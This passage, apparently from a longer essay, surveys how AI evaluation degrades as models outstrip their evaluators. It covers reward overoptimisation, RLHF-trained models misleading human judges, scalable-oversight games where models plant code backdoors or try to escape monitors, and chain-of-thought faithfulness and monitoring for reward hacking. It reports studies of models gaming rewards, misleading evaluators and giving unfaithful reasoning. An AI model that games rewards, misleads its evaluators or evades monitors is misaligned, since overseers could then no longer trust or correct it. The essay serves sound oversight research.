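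In the first example, suppose that training raises *f* from 0.10 to 0.50 and leaves *p* at 0.10. The share of accepted answers that are correct falls from 50% to 17%. But the evaluator now accepts 54% of all answers instead of 18%, so anyone who judges progress by the acceptance rate will think the generator has become three times as good. Training can offset this fall if it also raises *p*, but *p* would have to rise from 0.10 to about 0.36 to bring the share back to 50%.

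*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports an experiment in which a language model solved reasoning problems and its reward came from a model evaluator's answers to questions about the solutions. Accuracy rose strongly at first, but when training continued well past that point, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The language model had learned to produce wrong solutions that made the evaluator answer "Yes", and its written reasoning had become formulaic and had little to do with the problem.

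### How far a score can be pushed

Overoptimisation means pushing a measured score so far that true quality stops improving or gets worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how it develops. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they treated the scores of a large "gold" reward model as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then optimised a language model against the smaller models' scores.

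They needed a measure of how much optimisation had taken place, and chose the KL divergence between the optimised model and the starting model. To compute it, one takes the answers that the optimised model now gives, works out how many times likelier each has become than it was for the starting model, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. It is zero if nothing has changed. Gao and colleagues wrote *d* for its square root and found that the gold score followed one of two curves, depending on the method:

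best-of-*n* selection: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*).

*R* is the gain in gold score over the starting model. In best-of-*n* selection, the model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The constant α describes how fast true quality improves at first, and β describes how strongly the reward model's errors reduce that improvement as optimisation continues. Both constants differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model's size and the amount of data used to train it.

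Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. For best-of-*n* selection, the peak is at *d* = α/2β, and the gain is gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is where log *d* = α/β − 1, and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-*n* selection peaks at *d* = 2.5. The KL divergence for this method is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so the peak corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers, and picking from more would give a worse result. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-*n* curve after seeing data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve is probably wrong very close to *d* = 0, where its slope is infinite.

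Ordinary random error in the scores would not explain the fall. If each score were the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, answers with higher scores would still be better on average, though by less than the scores suggest. If the noise had the same variance as the true quality, half of the apparent gain would be real. Because the gold scores fell, Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise has some other form or something else caused the fall, such as answers unlike any in the reward model's training data.

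Larger reward models and more data delayed the fall and raised the peak. A generator with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion, so the more capable generator did not exploit the reward model much sooner. That is mildly reassuring, although the comparison covers only two sizes, both tiny by current standards.

Later work has confirmed the rise and fall with other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train on human preferences without building a separate reward model, so leaving out the reward model doesn't remove the problem. (A quadratic curve in *d* fitted about as well, so the exact shape is less certain than its existence.)

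Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how much optimisation a given amount of data supports. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The attainable gain in true quality grew roughly as

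√min(log *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and *K* the KL divergence allowed. As long as *K* is the smaller quantity, more optimisation brings more quality. Beyond log *M*, the data cannot support any further gain, and continuing risks overoptimisation. The logarithm makes extra data a slow remedy. Ignoring constants, going from ten thousand comparisons to a hundred million doubles log *M* and raises the attainable gain by about 41%. Aouad and colleagues prove the rule for a simplified case in which the quality of answers follows a normal distribution, and it fitted their measurements closely. As in the earlier experiment, though, a reward model played the part of the truth, so the results cover mistakes in learning the evaluator's judgements and not mistakes in the judgements themselves.

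### When the evaluators are people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied whether training could also make human judgements less accurate. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which bases the reward on people's judgements, to train models on two tasks with known solutions. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a given problem.

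For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of such arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests. They then had people judge answers from before and after training to 250 questions per task. The 35 evaluators for the reading task had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on tests of their own. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which model had produced an answer.

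Training barely changed how often the model was right, but it changed the verdicts a good deal:

| | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts, before → after | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False acceptance rate, before → after | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

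Wen and colleagues calculated the false acceptance rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so easier or harder questions can't explain the increase. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't trying less hard. In the reading task, the trained model's invented evidence was more convincing and its arguments contradicted themselves less. Its programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on tests. One wrong program passed all the tests its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own. When Wen and colleagues trained the model on the true verdicts instead, its accuracy improved and its wrong answers misled people far less.

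Researchers have often cited this as evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but Chandna, Fluri and Carroll cast serious doubt on that reading in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They inspected the code and found that, in the reading task, the passages were cut so short during training that about 86–88% of the questions could no longer be answered from them. The reward models were not given the passages. The generator therefore had little chance of finding the right answer and the reward model could not recognise it, so training could reward almost nothing except sounding convincing. When they reran the original set-up, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

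Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward, a newer model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and it no longer fell as the reward rose. When they shortened the passages again but kept their other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy still didn't fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the difference in accuracy, but not all of the original result. Wen and colleagues told them that limited information was part of the design, because real evaluators also lack the time to check everything. Chandna and colleagues reply that the original paper doesn't mention this.

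The re-examination covers one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. It found milder problems in the programming task, where training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. The measurements of human error remain valid, and they show that training can greatly raise people's false acceptance rate without anyone intending it, but not that this is the normal result of RLHF. In terms of the formula, training raised *f* and left *p* almost unchanged when the reward carried hardly any information about correctness, but *p* rose when the model could produce correct answers and the reward model could recognise them. The experiment is therefore more relevant to tasks where evaluators cannot check the answer than to tasks where they can.

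### What the countermeasures achieve

Early stopping means ending the optimisation before true quality starts to fall. It preserves the gain already made but doesn't add to it. A common variant reduces the reward as the model moves further from the starting model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier and did not improve true quality at a given distance, although they warn that the result may depend on their settings. Developers can't tell when to stop from the score being optimised, because it keeps rising after true quality peaks. Aouad and colleagues' rule offers a rough guide based on the amount of data. Otherwise, developers need some accurate judgements of the current model's answers to see where quality peaks.

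An ensemble is a group of reward models that each score every answer. If an answer exploits a quirk of one model, the others may score it lower, so a cautious developer can use the lowest score. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposed this remedy, and Aouad and colleagues count it among those that can reduce the damage. An ensemble does little against mistakes that all its models share, which are likely if the models learned from the same human judgements.

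Fresh labels address the change in the generator more directly. After a round of training, people judge the new model's answers, and the developer retrains the reward model on those judgements so that it learns about new mistakes. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated this with a gold reward model in place of people. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and the improvement levelled off after about three rounds. Restarting each round from the original model was the most reliable approach, though it left less room for optimisation. The gold model's labels were correct by definition, whereas people who can't see a mistake will label the answer as correct in every round.

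Labels based on the ground truth don't have this weakness, and a few of them may be enough. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, giving the evaluator the true answers to 10% of the problems, or even just 1%, prevented the late collapse in accuracy. This is encouraging for mathematics, where a developer can easily find problems with known answers to mix in. A developer who wants answers to open research questions would have to hope that the generator behaves the same way on problems without an answer key.

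## Why judging gets harder as the gap in ability grows

The false acceptance rate largely determines whether anyone can trust the answers an evaluator accepts. This rate may rise as the capability gap grows, because a more capable generator uses knowledge that the evaluator lacks, builds longer arguments, makes unfamiliar mistakes, and writes well whether or not it is right. Each of these reasons may hold on some tasks and not on others.

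### Knowledge that the evaluator lacks

An evaluator who checks answers against their own beliefs will mark a correct answer wrong whenever those beliefs are mistaken. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that this can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions, gets 80 right, and then grades two AI models by how often they agree with it. Both models get the same 80 right. Of the other 20, model A gets 5 right and model B gets 15, so their true scores are 85 and 95. The judge is wrong on all 20, so it marks the models' correct answers as wrong and their wrong answers as correct. It therefore gives model A a score of 95 and model B a score of 85.

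The proof assumes that the better models get everything right that the judge gets right, which is only roughly true of real models. Dorner and colleagues also had Llama-3-70B grade the ten models that led a public ranking on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Llama-3-70B itself scored 79% on the test. Its grades put the ten models badly out of order, though not in reverse.

This step fails when the evaluator has evidence that doesn't depend on their own knowledge. Someone who barely knows the rules of chess can find out which of two grandmasters is stronger by looking up who won their games. Elo ratings reduce a player's wins, draws and losses to a single number, without considering the moves. This works because chess produces many clear results quickly. A government can't choose between two pension plans this way, because it will see the result of only one, decades later.

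### What a sample of expert labels can repair

One remedy is to have experts check some of the judge's verdicts and correct for its average error. Suppose that a judge passes 80% of a model's 10,000 answers. Experts check 200 of them and find that the judge's pass rate on those was 5 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 75%. Dorner and colleagues worked out how many expert labels this saves compared with using experts alone. If the judge's verdicts are free and unlimited, the saving depends only on ρ, the correlation between the verdicts and the ground truth:

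labels needed with the judge = (1 − ρ²) × labels needed without it.

The paper's main theorem is that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. In the formula, ρ² is then at most one half.

To see why a fairly accurate judge helps so little, suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the judge grades 900 of those 1,000 answers correctly. In a favourable case, the judge rejects all 100 wrong answers but also rejects 100 correct ones. Half of its rejections are then mistaken, and it saves 44% of the labels. If it instead accepts 50 wrong answers and rejects 50 correct ones, it saves only 20%. In tests on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chat questions, Dorner and colleagues rarely saw savings above 50%, and only when one of the best available models judged much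 weaker ones.

High agreement with experts is not enough to rank models reliably. A judge that agrees with the truth 85% of the time can misstate a model's score by up to 15 points in either direction, so without further assumptions it can reliably rank only models that are more than 30 points apart. The best models often differ by a point or two, and ranking them would require agreement above 99%.

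The theorem is about a model's average score, so it doesn't show whether a particular answer is right. It also assumes that the experts' labels are correct. If the model is more capable than the experts too, their labels may have the same problem as the judge's verdicts.

### What an evaluator cannot tell apart

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, preprint, October 2026) gives a more general account of the evaluator's limits. It starts from the principle that an evaluator must give the same verdict to any two things that look the same to it. Each evaluator therefore sorts all possible inputs into groups whose members it cannot tell apart. Mahran calls this sorting a partition, and defines one for the examinee, the system under test, in the same way.

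His small example uses 20 possible worked solutions to a problem. Each has a final answer from 0 to 9 and reasoning that is either valid or flawed. The judge reads only the final answer, so it can distinguish only 10 groups, each containing one valid and one flawed solution. In the judge's "echo test", it sends the examinee a solution, and the examinee must return one that looks the same to the judge.

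Suppose one examinee reads both the reasoning and the answer, while another reads only the answer. If each always replies with a valid solution that reaches the answer it was given, both pass all 20 cases. Their replies are identical, so the judge cannot discover that the first examinee can recognise flawed reasoning. But an examinee that misreads every 8 as a 3 has to give the same reply to both numbers, so it fails on one of them.

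Mahran proves both results in general. If every question has an acceptable reply, an examinee that can tell apart all the inputs its evaluator can tell apart can pass any test the evaluator can grade. An examinee that cannot tell two inputs apart must fail on at least one of them if the evaluator tries both and no reply is acceptable for both. Passing every echo test can therefore show that an examinee distinguishes at least as much as its evaluator, but not how much more. Harder questions don't change this if the evaluator still cannot see the relevant difference in the replies.

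The theorems assume that the examinee has no memory of earlier questions and that its reply depends only on what it perceives. Any randomness has to count as part of the input. The theorems also assume that each agent can either always or never tell two given inputs apart. To be sure of exposing every confusion, the evaluator would have to try every possible input, which is infeasible for anything as varied as written text.

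The results show that suitable replies exist, but not that the examinee can work them out or would choose to give them. An examinee can also tell inputs apart without being competent. For example, a program that copies its input back passes every echo test but can't solve a single problem. The theory also doesn't predict how quickly evaluation gets worse as the capability gap widens.

A more capable system may still miss things its evaluator notices. Mahran expects that two agents will usually each notice some things the other misses, which is a reason to combine evaluators. If a second judge in the example reads only the reasoning, the two judges together can tell all 20 solutions apart. Another evaluator helps only if it distinguishes a pair of solutions that the others confuse, so adding copies of the same judge does not help.

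### Longer arguments and unfamiliar mistakes

A long argument gives an evaluator more chances to miss something. Suppose one step in a hundred is wrong and a reader notices nine in ten of the wrong steps. Then one step in a thousand has an error the reader misses. A 10-step argument has about a 1% chance of containing at least one such error, while a 1,000-step argument has a 63% chance.

A more capable generator may also make fewer mistakes per step. If it makes a tenth as many, the 63% drops to about 10%. A second reader who also catches nine wrong steps in ten would have the same effect, but only if the two readers miss different errors. Length is therefore a problem mainly when arguments grow faster than the error rate falls, or when the remaining errors are too subtle for any reader to catch. Dividing an argument into parts that people can check separately makes the work manageable,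 though every part still needs a competent reader.

Unfamiliar mistakes are harder to reason about in this way. An experienced teacher marks quickly partly because students tend to go wrong in the same few places. If an AI system goes wrong elsewhere, the teacher could check the wrong lines out of habit. Human evaluators may plausibly have this problem, but the evidence about AI judges suggests a different one. Mahran cites work by Goel and colleagues, who found that an AI judge gives a candidate higher scores when the candidate's mistakes resemble the judge's own. Such a judge is most likely to miss familiar mistakes, so it may help to choose a judge whose weaknesses differ from the candidate's.

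People can also learn to recognize a system's unfamiliar mistakes, but only if someone first identifies them correctly, for example when a test fails or a proof checker rejects a step.

### Writing well without being right

The mathematician Terence Tao has remarked that AI has broken the link between good writing and good mathematics. A person who could write a fluent paper in the right notation had usually spent years studying the subject, so an editor could reasonably treat clumsy writing as a warning. A language model can write fluently even when its mathematics is wrong. This matters little to a referee who checks every line, but an editor deciding which of 200 submissions to send to a referee loses a quick way to sort them.

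Tao's remark is an expert's observation, not a measurement. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured something related in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, using four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the experiments on opinions, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then discussed the proposal by text, typically for about 14 minutes, with an AI system or a person trying to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to an AI system or a person.

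The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters voted on which issues to use, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI by 21.3 pence.

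The AI systems' persuasive advantage seems to come from the amount of information they give. When the researchers limited the systems to roughly the debaters' message length and writing speed, the systems did no better than debaters who had practised against them. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the different groups of persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75%. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making more inaccurate claims, as the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

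The experts in this study competed with AI, and the people it persuaded were ordinary survey participants. Nobody had asked the participants to look for errors, and policy opinions have no agreed correct answers to check against. AI's effect on opinion also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. The study is good evidence that a large number of claims can persuade people whether or not the claims are true. It doesn't show that AI can persuade specialists of something false in their own field.

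The result with shorter messages suggests that evaluators could protect themselves by limiting length or correcting their scores for it, but a correction can make judgments worse when length is a sign of quality. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested such a correction on machine-written summaries that people had rated. The longer summaries tended to be better, with a correlation of 0.79 between length and rating, and the correction made an AI judge worse at finding the best ones. It helped on a different collection, where length had little to do with quality. An evaluator needs some ground truth to know whether length is related to quality in the work being judged.

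### Measuring oversight against the gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how an overseer's chance of success depends on the gap. They had language models play four games in which one side oversees and the other tries to defeat the oversight. Each model received an Elo rating for each role in each game. If the overseer's rating is *G* and its opponent's is *H*, then

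chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

Equal ratings give 50%, and an overseer 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time.

For general ability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line, and level off once nothing is left to learn. On the rising part,

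rating in the game = starting rating + α × (general rating − minimum needed),

where α says how many points of skill in the game come with each point of general ability. A simple counting game showed all three parts of the curve. In the four oversight games, the slopes differed a good deal:

| Game | Overseer's task | As general ability rises | Overseer's success at a 400-point general gap |
|---|---|---|---|
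| Mafia | Villagers identify the hidden opponent among them | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the correct side after two models argue | Judges improve, debaters do not | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer spots a fault planted in a program | Both sides improve, opponents faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Monitors improve, opponents hardly change | 9.4% |

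The debate figure is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. Whether debate can help the judge is a separate question. The low figures elsewhere also need caution, because the models' general ratings spanned 274 points, from 1,103 to 1,377, so every estimate at a 400-point gap extrapolates the fitted lines beyond any pair that played. The models also date from early 2025 or before and were playing roles assigned in a prompt.

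In Backdoor Code, more capable models more often planted a fault that worked, but reviewers were no more likely to miss a working fault when a more capable model had written it. The experiment therefore shows attackers becoming more competent programmers, but gives no evidence that their faults became subtler. This weakens what looks like the clearest case of attackers gaining on reviewers.

Engels and colleagues also calculated whether a chain of overseers would do better. A trusted model oversees one that is slightly stronger, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a stronger one, and so on. Every step has to succeed. If each point of general ability adds one point of skill on both sides, a chain of *n* equal steps succeeds with probability

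(1 + 10^((*g*/*n* − *a*)/400))^(−*n*),

where *g* is the total gap in general ability and *a* is the overseer's advantage in the game when both sides are equally capable.

When the gap is 800 points and the game favours overseers by 400, a single step succeeds 9% of the time. Using four steps, the best number here, raises this to 33%, because each step is much easier, even though all four have to work. If the game favours neither side, one step succeeds about 1% of the time and two steps do slightly worse. Chains therefore help when overseeing is easier than evading oversight for equally capable players, but they can't create that advantage.

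The success rates in the table already use the best number of steps for each game, but at a gap of 400 points a chain still fails more than half the time in three of the four games, and success generally falls further as the gap grows. The calculation treats the steps as independent, but a single early failure could undermine every later step if a model that has evaded its overseer goes on to oversee the next one.

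### Evaluators can improve too

AI progress can improve evaluators as well as the systems they judge, but much of the argument from the capability gap treats the evaluator as fixed. In all four games that Engels and colleagues studied, models with greater general capability were also better overseers, although the gain in Backdoor Code was small. An organisation may therefore be able to keep the gap narrow by using newer models as judges, if it has reason to trust them.

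Tools can help even when the evaluator's ability stays the same. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys AI judges that reach a verdict through explicit checks rather than only reading what they are given. A judge that can run a program may find a failure it would have missed by reading the code. In Mahran's terms, the judge and its tools together can tell more things apart than the judge alone.

Tools can also let a judge exceed the limit that Dorner and colleagues proved, because their theorem applies only when the judge is no more accurate than the model. For example, a clerk with a calculator can grade long multiplications more accurately than a gifted mathematician can do them mentally, even though the clerk is worse at mathematics.

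There is less evidence on training people. Hackenburg and colleagues note that human board game players have improved through exposure to programs that outplay them. But when they gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them, the debaters' persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could have been chance. The training was in how to persuade, though, and an evaluator who learns where a system tends to go wrong might benefit more.

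These improvements are more useful if they help evaluators find the errors that the generator's extra ability creates. An evaluator who relies on an AI tool also has to decide how far to trust it. For example, people can test a tool that looks for flaws in new mathematics only on mathematics whose flaws they have already found.

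## What the written reasoning tells an evaluator

A pupil asked to simplify 16/64 might cross out the two sixes and write 1/4. The answer is right but the method is invalid, since crossing out the sixes in 26/64 gives 2/4 instead of 13/32. A teacher who reads the working can catch the error at once, but one who looks only at answers will give full marks and won't discover the problem until the pupil meets a fraction for which the method fails.

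An evaluator can judge only a system's result, which is called outcome evaluation, or judge each step of its reasoning, which is called process evaluation. Both are possible for language models because most now write out intermediate reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Process evaluation is attractive when the system is much more capable than the evaluator, because an evaluator who can't judge a conclusion may still follow the steps one at a time. How much it helps depends on how well the text records the system's work.

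In training, the simplest outcome reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It is easy to compute if something can check the answer, but a solution with nineteen sound steps and one mistake that makes the answer wrong gets the same 0 as gibberish. A process reward is the sum of scores for each step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that process rewards give more detailed feedback but are harder to collect and easier to exploit if badly specified. With a plain sum, for instance, a system could earn more by padding its solution with true but useless steps.

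### How a process reward model learns to judge steps

A process reward model is a reward model that scores each step of a solution. The best-known early test was OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). A model based on GPT-4 wrote step-by-step solutions to competition mathematics problems, and paid labelers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first wrong step. The final training set contained about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. To make the labels more useful, the researchers mostly showed labelers solutions that had reached a wrong answer but that the current reward model rated highly, since the reward model had to be mistaken about at least one step in each.

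The process reward model learned to predict, after each step, the probability that the step was correct. A solution's overall score was the product of these probabilities. Ten steps at 98% each give 82%, and if one of them drops to 10%, the score falls to 8%. The product also penalises length. A sound solution of fifty steps at 98% each scores 36%, less than the 42% for a ten-step solution with nine steps at 98% and one at 50%.

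For comparison, Lightman and colleagues trained an outcome reward model to predict only whether a solution's final answer was correct. Each reward model then picked one solution per problem from as many as 1,860. The process reward model picked a correct answer for 78.2% of the test problems, well above the outcome reward model, and its lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the process reward model scored 72.9%, against 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

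The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the researchers ran a more controlled comparison with small models, using the large process reward model in place of human labellers. Step labels still worked best. Whole-solution labels from the large reward model, which could reject a right answer with bad reasoning, worked better than labels from checking the final answer. The 16/64 problem therefore makes final-answer labels somewhat less useful in practice, and knowing where a solution went wrong helps further.

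An earlier study by Uesato and colleagues found that the two methods did about equally well on primary-school mathematics. Lightman and colleagues think the amount of step labelling explains the difference, since their own results were also close when they used few step labels. Two features of their experiment limit how far its results apply to systems more capable than their evaluators. The labellers knew the correct final answers, which nobody would have for an open research problem. The researchers also scored the selected solutions by final answer, so the 78.2% may include some that reached the correct answer through faulty reasoning.

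### Step-level grading since then

Process reward models are now common. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls them a central component of using extra computing power to get better answers and of working out which steps deserve credit. *VeriGate* (2026), however, describes them as potentially biased, miscalibrated and open to exploitation, because they are learned models rather than the ground truth. It treats outcome rewards as more reliable when the checker is trustworthy, and tries to add step scores without losing that reliability.

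Part of the problem is how steps are labelled. Human labelling is expensive, so developers have automated it, often by estimating a step's value from what happens afterwards. For example, they might have a model finish a solution many times from a given step and count how often it reaches the right answer. This method would fail to catch the error in simplifying 16/64 by crossing out the sixes. That step leaves 1/4, which is correct, so every continuation would reach the right answer and the bad step would get the highest score. Such a label still measures outcomes, because it estimates how likely a step is to lead to success. According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), developers use the same kind of estimate for AI agents, whose individual actions are often neither clearly right nor clearly wrong.

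That paper proposes replacing the learned judge with a program that checks whether each step returns the right type of output. Such a check needs no labels and is hard to fool, but a program that confirms that a step returned a date may be unable to check whether the date is correct.

Other researchers doubt that step labels are needed. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that if the training data cover the relevant situations well enough, learning from outcomes isn't fundamentally harder than learning from step scores, though it may take more data as solutions get longer. The proof assumes that the outcome score is the sum of the true step scores, so a bad step always lowers the total. Cancelling the sixes breaks that assumption. *Inducing Process Supervision* offers a practical method for doing without step labels. It trains a model to judge whether final answers are correct,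 letting it reason in writing first and rewarding only correct verdicts. The model gets better at checking steps because checking them helps it reach the right verdict. This works to the extent that the correctness of the answer depends on the validity of the steps.

### Grading whole proofs

By early 2025, leading models matched top human participants on the AIME, an American mathematics contest where each answer is just a number. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could also write proofs. It used the six problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of their release, so the first models tested could not have seen the solutions. Eleven models attempted each problem four times. Four judges, all with experience at or near the level of a national olympiad team, marked 132 solutions each. Each problem had two judges and was worth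 seven points.

The best model, a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42, or 30%. Seven of the eleven models scored below 5%, and only one of their 168 solutions earned full marks. The most common faults were logical, such as unjustified leaps. Models often checked a pattern for small numbers and then asserted that it always held, which may be enough to guess a numerical answer but isn't a proof. Training on final answers had also affected how some models wrote their solutions. One problem asked for all whole numbers with a certain property, and the model QwQ correctly worked out that every even number has it. It then gave its final answer as 2, apparently because it had been trained to put a single number in a box.

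Human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, but the models almost always claimed to have succeeded. Most of the language models that Petrov and colleagues tried as graders gave far too many points.

The scores in *Proof or Bluff?* are long out of date and don't indicate what current systems can prove. In July 2025, an advanced version of Google's Gemini officially reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which also requires full proofs (listed in the references of *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, 2025). *Proof or Bluff?* still shows that a system can do very well on final answers while its reasoning is mostly unsound, and that checking only the final answers would not have revealed this.

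### When the reasoning is worth reading

A chain of thought helps an evaluator if it is legible and complete and reflects what produced the answer. Suppose the pupil simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the sixes in their head, then writes "divide top and bottom by 16". The working is easy to follow and has no gaps, so the teacher approves it and learns nothing about the pupil's bad habit.

A valid mathematical proof is valid however its author found it, so an evaluator who wants to know whether the theorem is true only needs the proof to be legible and complete. Gaps in a proof are fairly easy to spot because the rules of logic determine what has to be there. When o3-mini, one of the models in *Proof or Bluff?*, called an essential step "trivial", the judges could see that an argument was missing. Most other work has no such rules. If a model recommends one of five job applicants and lists her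 qualifications, every reason may be true and relevant even if something else, such as the order of the applications, determined the choice. An evaluator who can't check the recommendation directly would want to know if this had happened.

A model's solutions can become harder to check as its answers become more accurate. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model on primary-school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct answers. People with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when judging its solutions as when judging solutions from before this training. The researchers then tried a game with three players. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A "helpful" prover was rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover was rewarded for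 wrong solutions that it accepted. After each round, the researchers retrained the verifier on the new solutions.

People became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although the game had optimised them for a small model, not people. However, the helpful prover gained less accuracy than a model trained only to be correct, which Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". People also became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, so a generator trained to mislead a weak verifier can also mislead people. Training the verifier requires known answers, which are plentiful in primary-school mathematics.

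### Planted hints

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful when it matches the reasoning that actually led to the answer. They can't observe that reasoning directly, so they look for known influences on the answer that the chain of thought leaves out.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models' chains of thought mention what influenced their answers. Two models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If a model changed its answer to the one in the hint, the hint had very probably caused the change, and a faithful chain of thought should have mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, averaged over six kinds of hint. The unfaithful chains of thought tended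 to be longer than the faithful ones, so the models weren't leaving the hint out to save space.

Written reasoning is more revealing when the model has to use it to get the answer. A model can use a hint such as "the answer is A" without any written working, so it may leave the hint out of its reasoning. The rates above therefore don't mean that most written reasoning is false. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reports a similar experiment with hints that took real work to use. The models nearly always wrote that work out.

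*Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models not trained to reason at length, although the comparison used only one kind of hint and one set of questions. It also describes experiments that altered the chain of thought by cutting it short, inserting mistakes or rewording it. If a model gives the same answer after losing half of its reasoning, the lost half probably didn't matter. Faithfulness varied with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so an evaluator can't rely on a single rate. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even without planted hints. It gave models ordinary questions and looked for inconsistencies, such as different lines of argument that supported the same answer to contradictory questions. Models trained to reason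 at length did better than others but were not entirely faithful.

OpenAI defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour, such as whether it is deceiving someone. A chain of thought can leave out a good deal and still contain the one fact the monitor needs for that prediction. It can also be accurate throughout but omit the key factor.

*CoT Monitoring* (2025) gives the most encouraging evidence that weaker evaluators can monitor stronger models. OpenAI researchers used GPT-4o to check a more advanced model during training for reward hacking, which means earning reward through an unintended shortcut, such as tampering with the tests for a program. GPT-4o could not have done the stronger model's work, but it could recognise plans to cheat in the chain of thought, and it detected reward hacking much better when it could read that reasoning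 than when it saw only the model's actions and outputs.

### Why developers try not to grade the reasoning

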